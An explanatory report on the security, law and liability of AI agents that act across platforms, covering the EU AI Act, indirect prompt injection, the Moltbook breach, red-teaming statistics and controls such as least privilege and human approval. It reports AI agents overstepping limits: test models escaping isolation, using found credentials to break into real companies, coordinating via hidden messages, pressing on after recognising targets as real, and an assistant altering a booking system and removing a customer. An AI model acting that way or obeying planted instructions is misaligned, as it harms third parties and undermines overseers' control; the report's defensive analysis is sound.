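# AI agents that act across platforms: security standards, existing law and liability

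## What is an AI agent that acts across platforms, and who stands behind it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools, with little human approval in between. The tools are other programs, such as a mailbox, a customer database, a web browser or a payment service. Many of them belong to companies other than the one running the agent. Here, a platform is any such outside service on which the agent acts. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process invoices, screen job applications and write code, and individuals use them to fill in forms, order goods and book travel. An agent has access to private information and can act on it, so an insecure one can leak data or enter systems without permission. Several companies may then disagree about which of them was responsible. Most of the laws on privacy, computer security and liability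 for harm that would settle the dispute were written before agents were in common use.

### What makes software an agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five functional characteristics of AI agents. Suppose a shop employee tells an agent to deal with the day's refund requests. The agent breaks the job into smaller tasks and puts them in order. It calls tools, such as the customer database, where it looks up each order. It moves from one step to the next without asking the employee to approve each. It changes things outside itself by refunding money, sending an email and marking the order as refunded. It also adjusts to results. If the payment service rejects an expired card, the agent tries another method or hands the case to a person.

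An AI agent consists of a model, which only produces output, mostly text, and ordinary software around it that engineers call scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a list of available tools, checks its output for a request to use one, runs that tool, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the job is done or something stops it. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), likewise describes agents as having at least one generative model and scaffolding that equips it to take "a range of discretionary actions". The division matters for security because a developer can train a model to avoid certain actions, but a limit written into the scaffolding holds whatever the model outputs.

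A chatbot that only writes text would answer the same request by drafting a refund letter, which would have no effect until somebody sent it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas an agent can cause it directly. NIST made the same distinction when it asked for comments on systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excluded chatbots not set up to act on their own.

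The line is less clear in actual products. People can use the same ChatGPT window to ask a simple question or to buy something on a website, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests set off real actions. Their index covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and grades their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Agents that work through a browser were at levels 4 and 5. Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun. Six of the business agents could start without anyone asking, on a trigger such as a new email. Other agents paused for approval, but four of the browser agents did so only at risky steps such as logging in or paying.

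"Agentic AI" is a looser term. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves it for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over longer periods. Many other writers use it interchangeably with "AI agent".

### What the EU AI Act makes of agents

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has no legal category called "agent", but its definition of an AI system covers agents, as the European Commission confirms in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues check agents against each element. The autonomy clause covers agents that ask before every action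 and agents that never ask. Adaptation covers agents that build up a memory or change course on feedback. Agents use their tools to influence their environment. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left out a separate category for agents so that the definition would not need rewriting each time the technology changed.

The Act regulates the underlying model separately, usually as a "general-purpose AI model", and places duties on its developer. One agent can therefore involve two sets of rules for two different companies. The rules also depend on how the agent is used. An agent that ranks job applicants falls into the Act's high-risk class, while a customer-service agent running on the same model ordinarily does not. Nannini and colleagues therefore tell agent makers to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather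 than by identifying its type of architecture.

The Act's rules may not suit agents, even though its definition covers them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and neatly separated human roles, and that agents strain all of these assumptions. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", but a spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares (2026), who reported the statement in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts unsure how far the EU's powers extend to models still in testing.

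### How an agent reaches other platforms

The most orderly route is an interface meant for software, usually called an API (application programming interface). The platform publishes a list of requests it accepts from other programs, and the agent sends them in the required format. The platform can limit what a program may do, such as letting it read bookings but not cancel them, and can cut off a program that misuses its access. Many agents now connect this way through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking AI models to tools and data. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 supported it.

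An agent can also use a web browser. It loads the page, works out where the buttons and boxes are, then clicks and types. It can do this on sites that offer no software interface, and without the site owner's agreement or knowledge. Staufer and colleagues found six agents that identified themselves to websites with the same kind of label as an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses, which makes their visits look much like a customer's.

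Finally, the agent may use the user's own credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder is allowed in. An agent working in a browser where the user has already logged in, or on the user's own computer, can often do whatever the user can do. This route overlaps with the other two, because software interfaces also require credentials. The difference is how much access the credential gives. A company can issue a token that only allows reading one calendar and expires the same day. A mailbox password gives access to the whole mailbox, and the mail service has no easy way to tell the agent from the user. Lawyers and engineers use the term delegation when a person or organisation grants an agent part of its authority. Ideally the grant is limited and recorded, but handing over a password sets no limits and leaves no record of what was granted.

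### The parties behind an agent

Six parties can have a part in what an agent does, or suffer from it.

| Party | Part in the chain | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying AI model | How the model tends to respond, including its resistance to malicious instructions; the terms on which others may use it |
| Agent provider | Builds the model into an agent and supplies it | The scaffolding, the tools on offer, default permissions, approval steps and records of activity |
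| Deployer | Organisation that puts the agent to work in its own operations | Which accounts and databases the agent can reach, for which tasks, and who supervises it |
| User | Person who gives the agent its task | The instruction, and any approval for which the agent stops |
| Platform | Outside service on which the agent acts | Its software interface, log-in checks and terms of use, and whether to block agents |
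| Affected third party | Person or business whose data, money or systems the agent touches | Usually nothing |

At the refund desk, the shop is the deployer, the employee is the user, the payment and mail services are platforms, and the customer waiting for the money is the affected third party.

The AI Act's vocabulary is similar to this but not identical. A "provider" "develops an AI system and places it on the market" under its own name, and the Act also refers to providers of models. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity, so someone who runs an agent at home to sort family photographs is a user, not a deployer. Some writers use these terms differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for example, uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model to a particular use, which would normally be the system's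 provider under the Act.

No one in the chain behind an agent sees the whole system. The model developer usually has the most technical expertise, but as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it cannot foresee risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools, permissions and surroundings. The deployer knows those surroundings but cannot inspect the model. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a kit that customers use to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side can fully see or control what the other contributed. They also found that nearly all of the 30 agents depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A weakness in one of those models can therefore appear at once in many products from companies that did not train it.

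A single company can fill several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and also builds the agent, so it can coordinate safeguards across both layers in a way that a start-up renting another company's model cannot. Anthropic was both model developer and deployer when it set Claude to run a small vending machine in its own office, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. Roles can also shift with conduct. Under the Act, a customer that changes an agent's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that sorts 1,901 AI incidents by the Act's definitions, treats a provider that leaks material its users had entrusted to it as the deployer for that handling of the data.

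An agent may also have no company behind it. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, began as one developer's weekend project in Austria. It runs on the user's own machine and works with the user's existing apps. The project announced only in mid-2026 that a US non-profit foundation, with a paid staff, would look after it. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell it, and which disclaims the authors' liability. Microsoft has built a product on it, Microsoft Scout, and is the obvious agent provider for that product. It is much less clear who stands behind a copy that a hobbyist downloads, changes and connects to a work mailbox, since the hobbyist has done part of the provider's job and an employer may not know that it has become a deployer.

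### The kinds of rule

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. In the EU, a statute may be a regulation, such as the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, or a directive, which each state must first write into its national law.

Regulators publish guidance on how they interpret a statute, such as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). These guidelines are not binding, as ITdaily's *European Commission clarifies definition of AI systems* noted at the time, and a court may interpret the law differently. Some official papers carry even less weight. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, issued a report on agentic AI in January 2026 that is expressly not guidance.

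A technical standard is a detailed specification, written by a standards body, for how to build, test or manage something. Following one is normally voluntary. European standards bodies are writing "harmonised" standards for the AI Act. Once the EU has formally recognised one of these standards, a company that meets it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, even though no parliament voted on it.

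A contract binds the parties that agreed to it. An agent provider and a deployer can agree on who pays if the agent fails, and a platform can forbid agents in its terms of use. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, a contract between provider and deployer does not allocate the loss to the person harmed, who never signed it. That person may have to rely on a court to impose liability, which means ordering one party to compensate another for harm. Some of this liability rests on statutes, but in the United States and other common-law countries, much of it comes from principles that judges developed case by case.

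### Controller, processor, negligence and strict liability

Data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Commission gives the example of a brewery that hires a payroll company. The brewery is the controller because it decides whom to pay, how much and when. The payroll company, which supplies the computer system and stores the staff records, is the processor. Two organisations that jointly decide why and how data is used are joint controllers, and one organisation can be a controller for some uses and a processor for others. An agent provider that reads a deployer's mail only to carry out the deployer's tasks looks like a processor. If it also uses that mail to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose.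 The ICO lists working out these roles along an agent's supply chain among the new risks that agents bring, but says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) summarises the American law, under which the injured person must ordinarily prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the person suffered an injury the law recognises, and the breach caused that injury. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. A typical example of negligence is a driver who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian.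 With an agent, much of the argument is likely to be about what reasonable care required, and a voluntary security standard can gain legal force indirectly as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Its best-known form applies to defective products. A commercial seller can owe compensation for an injury caused by a defect, even if the seller was careful. One reason courts have given is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured consumer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this form of liability to makers of defective software. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

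## How does an agent come to expose data or enter systems without permission?

A hypothetical travel company in Dublin, with yearly revenue of 60 million euros, buys an agent for email and bookings from a start-up, which built it on another firm's model. The travel company is the deployer, the start-up is the agent provider, and the firm that trained the model is the model developer. The agent has standing access to the company's mailbox, its customer database and the web, so nobody has to log it in or approve each use. It reads a supplier's email in which an attacker has hidden instructions, follows them, and sends 4,000 customer records, with names and passport numbers, to an outside server. Of those customers, 1,000 live in California.

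The agent did everything, using access the travel company had given it on purpose, and the attacker never logged in to any of the company's systems.

### From the email to the leak

The attacker's email contains only text, so a virus scanner finds nothing to block. The attacker can also hide the malicious passage from human readers, for instance by setting it in white on a white background. Reading new mail is part of the agent's job, so the scaffolding (the ordinary software around the model) fetches the message and adds it to the model's input. That input already contains the start-up's standing instructions and the task an employee set.

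The model receives all of this as one continuous text. Current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions with outside material like this, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers train their models to ignore orders in outside material, but the training only makes models less likely to obey them. In this case, the model obeys and outputs a request to search the customer database.

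The database is on the agent's list of tools, so the scaffolding runs the search with valid credentials and returns the records to the model as further input. The model then requests a transfer of the records to the attacker's server, which the scaffolding also carries out because the agent has permission to use the web. Finally, the agent finishes the employee's task and reports that it has dealt with the supplier's message.

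In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker. An agent that does so is called a hijacked agent. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model, which requires some access to the agent. An attacker may need only an email agent's address to attack it indirectly.

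CAISI describes hijacking as the latest form of an old weakness, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In one earlier form, attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the software send commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable remedy, because they receive both instructions and data as ordinary text. An agent also has to act on some of what it reads. If a supplier writes that a hotel has closed, the agent should look up the guests booked there. The attacker who wrote the hidden passage is requesting the same kind of action, but for a purpose nobody at the company would approve.

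### Why each step looks authorised

An investigator reading the travel company's logs might find no broken rule. The mail server accepted a message from a known supplier. The database answered a query from an account with permission to read customer records. The network allowed a web request from a program that makes them all day. Each check established that the agent was allowed to take that step, but not whose wishes it was carrying out.

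Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others. It is confused when someone with less authority gets it to misuse its own. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that also contained a file of billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and it overwrote the records.

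Hardy's compiler took its request from an identifiable user and could in principle have checked that user's permissions. The travel company's agent took its request from a paragraph in an email. The sender had no account on the company's systems, so there were no permissions to check, and the database received only the agent's credentials.

The confusion becomes a data leak when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If the agent could not reach private data, the attacker would have nothing to steal. If it read only text written by the company's own staff, an outsider could not instruct it. If it could not send anything out, the attacker would not receive the data. Each kind of access is harmless enough on its own that a company might approve it without much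 thought, especially if different people approve them at different times.

An email agent has all of them almost by definition, because a mailbox holds private correspondence, accepts messages from strangers and can send messages to anyone. The travel company also gave its agent access to the customer database and the web, which made the possible leak much larger. Cutting off the outward channel would have kept the passport numbers from leaving, but a hijacked agent could still have cancelled bookings or deleted records inside the company.

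### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Credentials can also leak without anyone hijacking an agent. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and message each other, became popular within days in January 2026. Many of its accounts belonged to people running the open-source agent OpenClaw. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz then browsed the site as ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found a way into its entire database.

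Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, included a key to the database. Including the key is normal with the database service Moltbook used, as long as the site's owner sets rules on which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had set none, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in the database. Its founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the job to AI.

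The database contained access tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, and each token was enough to take over that agent's Moltbook account. The agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz puts the number of exposed email addresses at 35,000. One table held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for early access to a planned product. The database also held 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents. Some of them contained working credentials for other companies' services, including keys to OpenAI's models, so Moltbook's mistake also exposed accounts at those companies.

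Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and the last of several repairs was in place by 01:00 on February 1. The first repair stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables but still let them change public posts, which the researchers confirmed by editing one. Later repairs stopped outsiders from changing posts and blocked access to private messages and to more tables that the researchers had found in the meantime. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed.

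All of this was a conventional failure of website security. Even an agent that resisted every hidden instruction would have lost its token, because the token was in Moltbook's database, outside the agent's control.

Repairing the database could not remove the agents' own weaknesses. An OpenClaw agent that reads Moltbook takes in text from strangers. If it also runs on its owner's computer with access to mail and files, it has the same dangerous combination as the travel company's agent. The two kinds of weakness can also make each other worse. Wiz pointed out that anyone able to change posts could have planted hidden instructions in text that thousands of agents were reading. Some agents had also added to the harm by sending each other keys in private messages, relying on the platform to keep them secret.

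Attackers can also reach an agent through add-ons. OpenClaw users can extend their agent with "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes program code that other people may have written. An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, since its owner installed the skill for that purpose. An attacker who writes a malicious skill therefore doesn't need to disguise it as an email or a web page, and the skill can use whatever access the agent already has. Wiz's findings concern Moltbook's database and don't measure how many agents or add-ons were abused.

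### How often hijacking succeeds

The measurements come from tests in which people tried to hijack agents, so they show how often an attempt works but give little indication of how often criminals try.

In January 2025, CAISI published an early and much-quoted US government test. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across planted instructions while doing a legitimate task, such as summarising messages. The test used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks against this particular model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks. The new attacks also worked in simulated settings they were not designed for, including a travel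 setting.

Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. CAISI attempted five harmful tasks 25 times each, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. Models do not give the same output every time, so an attacker who can send 25 emails has a better chance than one who sends a single email.

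Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and the percentages don't describe any model on sale today. The gap between 11% and 81% still matters for interpreting later results, because it shows how much a test that uses only known attacks can understate the danger.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time when participants addressed the model directly, and 29.8% of the time when they hid the instructions in other material.

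A later competition focused on hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and must use it to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

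Participants successfully attacked every model at least once, and 8,648 attacks succeeded in total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

These percentages can both overstate and understate the risk. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. However, the figures leave out successful attacks that left a visible trace, even though the travel company's customers would be harmed just as much if the agent mentioned the transfer afterwards. With those attacks included, Gemini 2.5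 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly double its headline rate.

The low success rates also count participants' early drafts. An attack that had worked once on one of the more resistant models worked again on that model at least half the time. The 44 attacks in the follow-up test that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit a weakness common to the way these models follow instructions.

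Models released during 2026 resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 working in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. That test contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, and single attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the same test.

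OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 also show that hidden instructions succeed more often than direct ones. Sol, the largest version, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, the most resistant of the three versions. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures can't be used to rank the companies' models, because the companies used different attacks and counted attempts differently.

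A start-up that rents one of these models cannot assume that its own agent will match the published figure, because part of the protection comes from software that the model's developer adds in its own products. VentureBeat reported that without those safeguards, attackers who adapted to the responses of Claude Opus 4.8 hijacked it in 31.5% of attempts in a browser. It also reported that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, repeated attempts raised the success rate from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

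In June 2026, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to hijack an agent all failed. He accepted that the way developers train models was making such attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Leaking passport numbers to a stranger's server would be irreversible in this sense. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

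### Harmful steps that no attacker ordered

Suppose instead that the travel company's agent cannot log in to an airline's booking site. It finds another firm's password in an old email and uses it to complete the booking. The employee asked only for a ticket, and nobody planted any instructions. This would be an uninstructed action, a harmful step that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. A filter that caught every hidden instruction would not prevent it.

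The best-documented cases come from model developers' own security tests. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during such tests. To learn how dangerous a model could be, a developer asks it to break into a target set up for the purpose, usually with some safeguards switched off. Nobody had told the models to attack real companies.

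OpenAI's case was the largest. In July 2026 it was giving several models, chiefly an unreleased research model, very hard hacking exercises on machines it had isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the models got around the isolation and searched for the answers to the exercises. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reported that the models ran their own code on 41 production servers there and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July that they also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

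Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own models only on July 20.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, during which models increasingly looked for hidden answers and tested the limits of their surroundings, and sometimes scored higher by doing so. The exercises made this worse because 198 of the 898 tasks were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on them. Agents that were supposed to work alone also found a way to leave each other messages, which they used to share credentials and divide up the work.

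Some agents noticed the problem in their recorded reasoning. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. Another concluded that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but a fellow agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists this exchange as an example of agents adopting goals from one another. It looks much like a hijacking, except that the instructions came from another of OpenAI's own agents rather than an outsider.

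Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to the news. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three intrusions. In August the company found a fourth, from January, among runs that its first search had missed. The tests came from an outside firm, Irregular. Their instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models got online without escaping from anything.

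The models went on to compromise real systems. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with an actual company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning identified the company as real, but it continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. None of the companies in the first three incidents had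 reported anything to Anthropic, and the first two that Anthropic got in touch with had not noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they met was part of a simulation. In September, it conceded that it had relied too much on the models' own statements. By then, its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody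 had authorised the attack.

Meta and Google have published far less. Meta stated on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes this incident to a configuration error. Irregular, which had also set up this test, told NPR that the incident was of the same kind as Anthropic's, in a broadcast carried by WUWM (2026). Meta declined to give NPR details of what its model had done.

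Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test run by Irregular in which an exercise used a real company's name. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found publicly in the others, and that it stopped once it identified the companies as real. The incidents at three of the four developers therefore arose from one testing firm's arrangements, which makes them weaker evidence of separate failures than the number of developers suggests. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems on its side.

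Accidental internet access cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

It is harder to judge what the incidents mean for an agent that answers email in a travel company. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about treating the 30% as a forecast of what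 they would do to a real company.

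## What would a security standard for agents require, and who is writing one?

NIST, the US standards agency, began asking how to secure AI agents in January 2026 and had not finished a standard for them by early December. Governments, industry groups and a private certifier have published their own advice, and their lists of controls overlap heavily. One of the fullest lists is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most of the controls limit the damage an agent can do when it obeys an attacker, and a few are meant to keep it from obeying one.

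### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings, although it needs only those of the person asking. The Dublin travel company made the same mistake on a larger scale by giving its agent access to 4,000 passport numbers, which it didn't need to handle a supplier's email. If the agent could have looked up only the names and dates of guests booked with that supplier, the attacker would have received a short list of names and dates.

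Narrow permissions are difficult to set because somebody has to decide in advance what each task needs, and companies buy agents partly to handle tasks that nobody has spelled out. If the supplier writes that a hotel has closed, the agent needs the guests' phone numbers and access to other hotels' booking systems. An agent with narrow permissions will stop and ask. The agencies describe an organisation that avoids these interruptions by giving a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and never reviews the decision. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate.

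Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access. The agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. They also want systems to check an agent's permission at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was correct when the agent started but is now out of date. Expiry alone would not have prevented the travel company's leak, which happened while the agent was working and its credentials would still have been valid. Issuing credentials on demand might have prevented it, because the agent would have had to request access to the customer database while handling a supplier's message, and the system issuing the credential could have refused. Expiry would have helped more at Moltbook, because a thief can't use expired access tokens. The main drawback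 of these measures is the engineering work, though long jobs also fail when a credential expires partway through. The measures also depend on knowing which agent is making a request. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) addresses that problem for NIST.

Isolation separates an agent from other systems, or splits its work among several agents that cannot use each other's access. The travel company could have had one agent read incoming mail without access to customer records, and another handle bookings without reading mail from strangers. This would have broken up the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out that made the leak possible. Isolation works only if there are tight limits on what the mail agent can pass to the booking agent. Free text can carry the attacker's instructions, which is why the agencies call for strict controls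 at each handover. A form with fields only for a booking number and a new date would carry much less, but it would lose any request that did not fit.

Isolation can also mean running the agent's code in a sandbox, a closed environment on a computer. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in a filing to NIST for using virtual machines rather than containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole separate computer. Containers are lighter, but they share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program out. Neither kind of sandbox would have protected the travel company, because its agent sent the records through a tool it was allowed to use. Sandboxing matters a great deal for agents that write and run code, such as the ones that reached Hugging Face's servers while OpenAI was testing them.

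Restricting network access might have been the easiest way to stop this particular leak. With a list of approved destinations, the agent could have reached airlines, hotels and payment services, but the network would have blocked connections to unknown servers. The company would then have to maintain the list, and its agent could not look up a guesthouse that nobody had added. Letting the agent read any site but send data only to approved ones would solve the guesthouse problem, but the agent could still leak data in the web address of a page it asks to read. An attacker might also use an approved channel, for example by having the agent email the records. The agencies therefore also recommend data loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing traffic for sensitive material. Passport numbers have a regular format, so such software could have spotted 4,000 of them fairly easily, unless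 the hijacked agent had first encoded them.

### Rules and people that can block an action

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that, in comments sent to NIST in March 2026, Perplexity, the security company CrowdStrike and others argued for at least one "deterministic" layer outside the model. A deterministic rule gives the same answer to the same request every time. It runs in ordinary software between the model and its tools, and the wording of an email can't change it. For example, the travel company's agent could have run under a rule that no task may export more than 20 customer records. The model would still have followed the attacker's instructions and requested the transfer, but the software would have blocked it.

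Writing good rules is harder than this example suggests. A travel company has legitimate reasons to send passport numbers to airlines, sometimes for a group of 50, so a limit of 20 would block real work, while a limit of 5,000 would have allowed the leak. A better rule would depend on the recipient as well as the number of records, so the company would need a reliable list of its airlines' addresses. The software trade group BSA told NIST that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to control with rules at all, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That objection is fair against rules that try to anticipate how an agent will do a task, but weaker against a rule about the final action, which applies however the agent got there.

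A stricter design prevents attackers from changing the agent's plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short computer program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the items the plan needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed policies. Hidden text can still falsify an item, such as a hotel's address, but it cannot add a step to the plan. On AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces from CAISI's hijacking tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is modest on average but largest for tasks whose next step depends on the content of an email, and a travel company has many of those.

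The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest having a second agent check each new task against policy before the first agent carries it out. This handles cases that no rule covers. But the second agent is also a language model, and an attacker who knows it is there can try to write text that deceives both agents.

Human approval is the most familiar control. The agencies want people to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending data out of the network, resetting systems or deleting critical records. The designer or operator should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself can be persuaded not to ask. Several companies that commented to NIST made similar proposals. Docusign, which makes electronic signature software, gave the example of an agent renewing a million-dollar contract without any checkpoint.

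Requiring user approval could prevent unwanted actions even when there is no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case in Australia where a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not undo the removal. A prompt asking the user to approve the removal would probably have prevented it.

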